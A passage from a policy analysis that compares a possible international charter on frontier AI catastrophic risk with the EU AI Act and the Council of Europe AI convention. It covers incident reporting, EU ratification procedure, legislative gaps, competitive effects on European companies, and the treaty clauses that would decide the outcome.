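| Who reports | The developer | The US government, if it considers this appropriate | The developer, then the US regulator |
| Who receives the report | The AI Office and possibly Portuguese authorities | Other members | The US regulator, then the international organisation |
| Deadline | Two days under the Code | None | 72 hours |
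| What officials can order | Safeguards or withdrawal from the EU | Nothing at international level | The US regulator can stop both versions |
| What happens after a refusal | The Commission fines the developer | Members discuss it | The US regulator punishes the developer, or members restrict trade with the United States |

Now suppose the newer version caused the damage and nobody had ever sold it in Europe. The Commission might have no power over how the developer handled that model, but the charter would work as before. This is the clearest advantage of a treaty over European law.

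The charter's weakness is that it depends on American officials. If they decided the model was too valuable to stop, Europeans could respond only by restricting trade, which would also hurt Europe. Under the AI Act, the Commission could still take the version sold in Europe off the market.

### How the EU joins a treaty

The convention followed the EU's usual procedure:

1. The Council authorises negotiations, and the Commission conducts them.
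2. The Council approves the signature. In August 2024, 24 national delegations voted in favour, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2024).
3. The Parliament accepts or rejects the finished text.
4. The Council gives final approval, normally by the same qualified majority it uses for EU laws.
5. The EU deposits its ratification.

The EU took 20 months to ratify the treaty after signing it. The process can take much longer if a treaty also covers matters that belong to the member states, because each of them must then ratify it too. The EU signed a trade agreement with Canada in 2016, and about ten member states had still not ratified it in 2025.

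The EU joined the convention alone because the text overlapped so much with EU law. When an agreement could affect common EU rules, the EU has the exclusive right to conclude it. The Council decided that each future AI agreement would need a fresh assessment. A charter on civilian frontier models would probably fall mostly under the EU's authority, since the AI Act already regulates them. If the charter also covered military models, every member state might have to ratify it separately.

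#### When Europe would need new laws

The EU needed no new legislation to join the convention. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) compares the convention with the AI Act and concludes that their definitions and exemptions match and that the Act already covers most of the duties. A charter on catastrophic risk might require more. The table compares some of its possible duties with current EU law.

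| Possible duty in a charter | Current EU law | What Europe would need |
|---|---|---|
| Test the most capable models | Already required | Nothing |
| Report serious incidents within 72 hours | "Without undue delay", with voluntary deadlines of 2 to 15 days | A small amendment |
| Report near misses | Mostly not required | An amendment |
| Apply safety duties to models that developers never sell | Disputed | An amendment |
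| License models above 10^24 FLOP | No licences, and a threshold ten times higher for systemic risk | A major new law |
| Limit military models | Outside the AI Act | Action by the member states |

### What a charter would mean for European companies

When the EU signed the convention in 2024, Ursula von der Leyen wrote that the AI Act "goes global", according to Eunews. Her phrase reflects a common argument for a treaty, that it would impose on foreign rivals the duties European companies already bear. The convention does little to achieve this because each member can choose how to deal with private companies. A charter with specific duties for every frontier developer could do more.

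The gain for European companies would still be smaller than it sounds, because foreign developers must already follow the AI Act when they sell models in Europe. Their advantage is that they usually depend less on European customers.

Suppose a French developer and an American one each earn €1 billion a year. The French company earns 60% of this in the EU, and the American company earns 20%. If European rules delay a new model's release in the EU by three months, they postpone up to €150 million of the French company's sales but only €50 million of the American company's. If a charter imposed the same delay everywhere, it would postpone up to €250 million of sales for each company. The French company would no longer be at a disadvantage, but it would be worse off than before. A charter makes competition fairer by raising the burden on rivals, and it may also raise the burden on Europeans.

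#### A second layer of rules

Companies that want simpler rules have good reason to ask whether a charter would duplicate the AI Act. A charter could define a serious incident differently or make developers repeat tests that a European regulator had already accepted. It could also require a separate report to an international office, in addition to the three that EU law can already require for one cyberattack.

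Careful drafting can prevent most of this. The convention allows EU countries to keep applying EU rules among themselves, as long as they respect its purpose. A charter could do the same and let companies send a single report to the AI Office, which would forward it to other members.

Trade restrictions would be harder to keep simple. If certified countries banned products that depended on uncertified AI, a German carmaker might have to ask hundreds of suppliers which AI systems they had used. That would be a new burden on companies that don't develop AI.

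#### Locking in rules that Europe wants to change

A treaty could also stop the EU from simplifying its own laws. Once the EU joins, it can't repeal the rules that implement the treaty without replacing them or breaching the treaty. The risk depends on how specific the treaty's obligations are.

Events in 2026 show how little the convention restricts Europe. The EU ratified it on 15 May, and in July it postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules until December 2027. If the convention took effect on 1 April 2027, the EU would be a party for eight months before some of the most important rules for implementing it applied. This probably wouldn't breach the convention, because its duties are so general and other EU laws, such as the GDPR, would cover part of the gap.

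A charter with exact numbers would be more restrictive. If it required members to regulate every model above 10^25 FLOP, the EU could not raise its own threshold to 10^26 without the other members' agreement. But if the charter set the threshold at 10^26, the EU could keep its stricter rule or relax it to that level. A treaty of this kind normally sets a minimum, so Europe could still simplify any rules that go beyond it.

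The charter's scope matters even more. If it covered only frontier models, the EU could still simplify or even repeal its rules on high-risk uses such as hiring software, and those rules attract most of the complaints.

#### The clauses that would decide it

Both predictions could come true, depending on what negotiators write.

| Subject | Wording that would make competition fairer | Wording that would add to Europe's burden |
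|---|---|---|
| Companies | Members must apply the duties to every frontier developer | Members may choose "other appropriate measures" |
| Scope | Only models above a high threshold | All AI that could affect safety |
| Incident reports | One report to a national regulator, which shares it | A separate report to an international office |
| Tests | Members accept each other's results | Each member can demand its own tests |
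| Thresholds | Experts can update them in an annex | Every member must agree to a change |
| Entry into force | The main duties wait for the United States and China | Any five ratifications are enough |

The clause on entry into force may be the most important for Europe. The EU usually accepts AI rules sooner than the countries it competes with, so a charter that needed few ratifications could bind European companies years before their main rivals. The EU took this risk with the convention, which it ratified before any country with a leading AI developer, but the added burden was small because EU law already covered the duties. Joining first would be a much greater burden if a charter required licences or limits on training.
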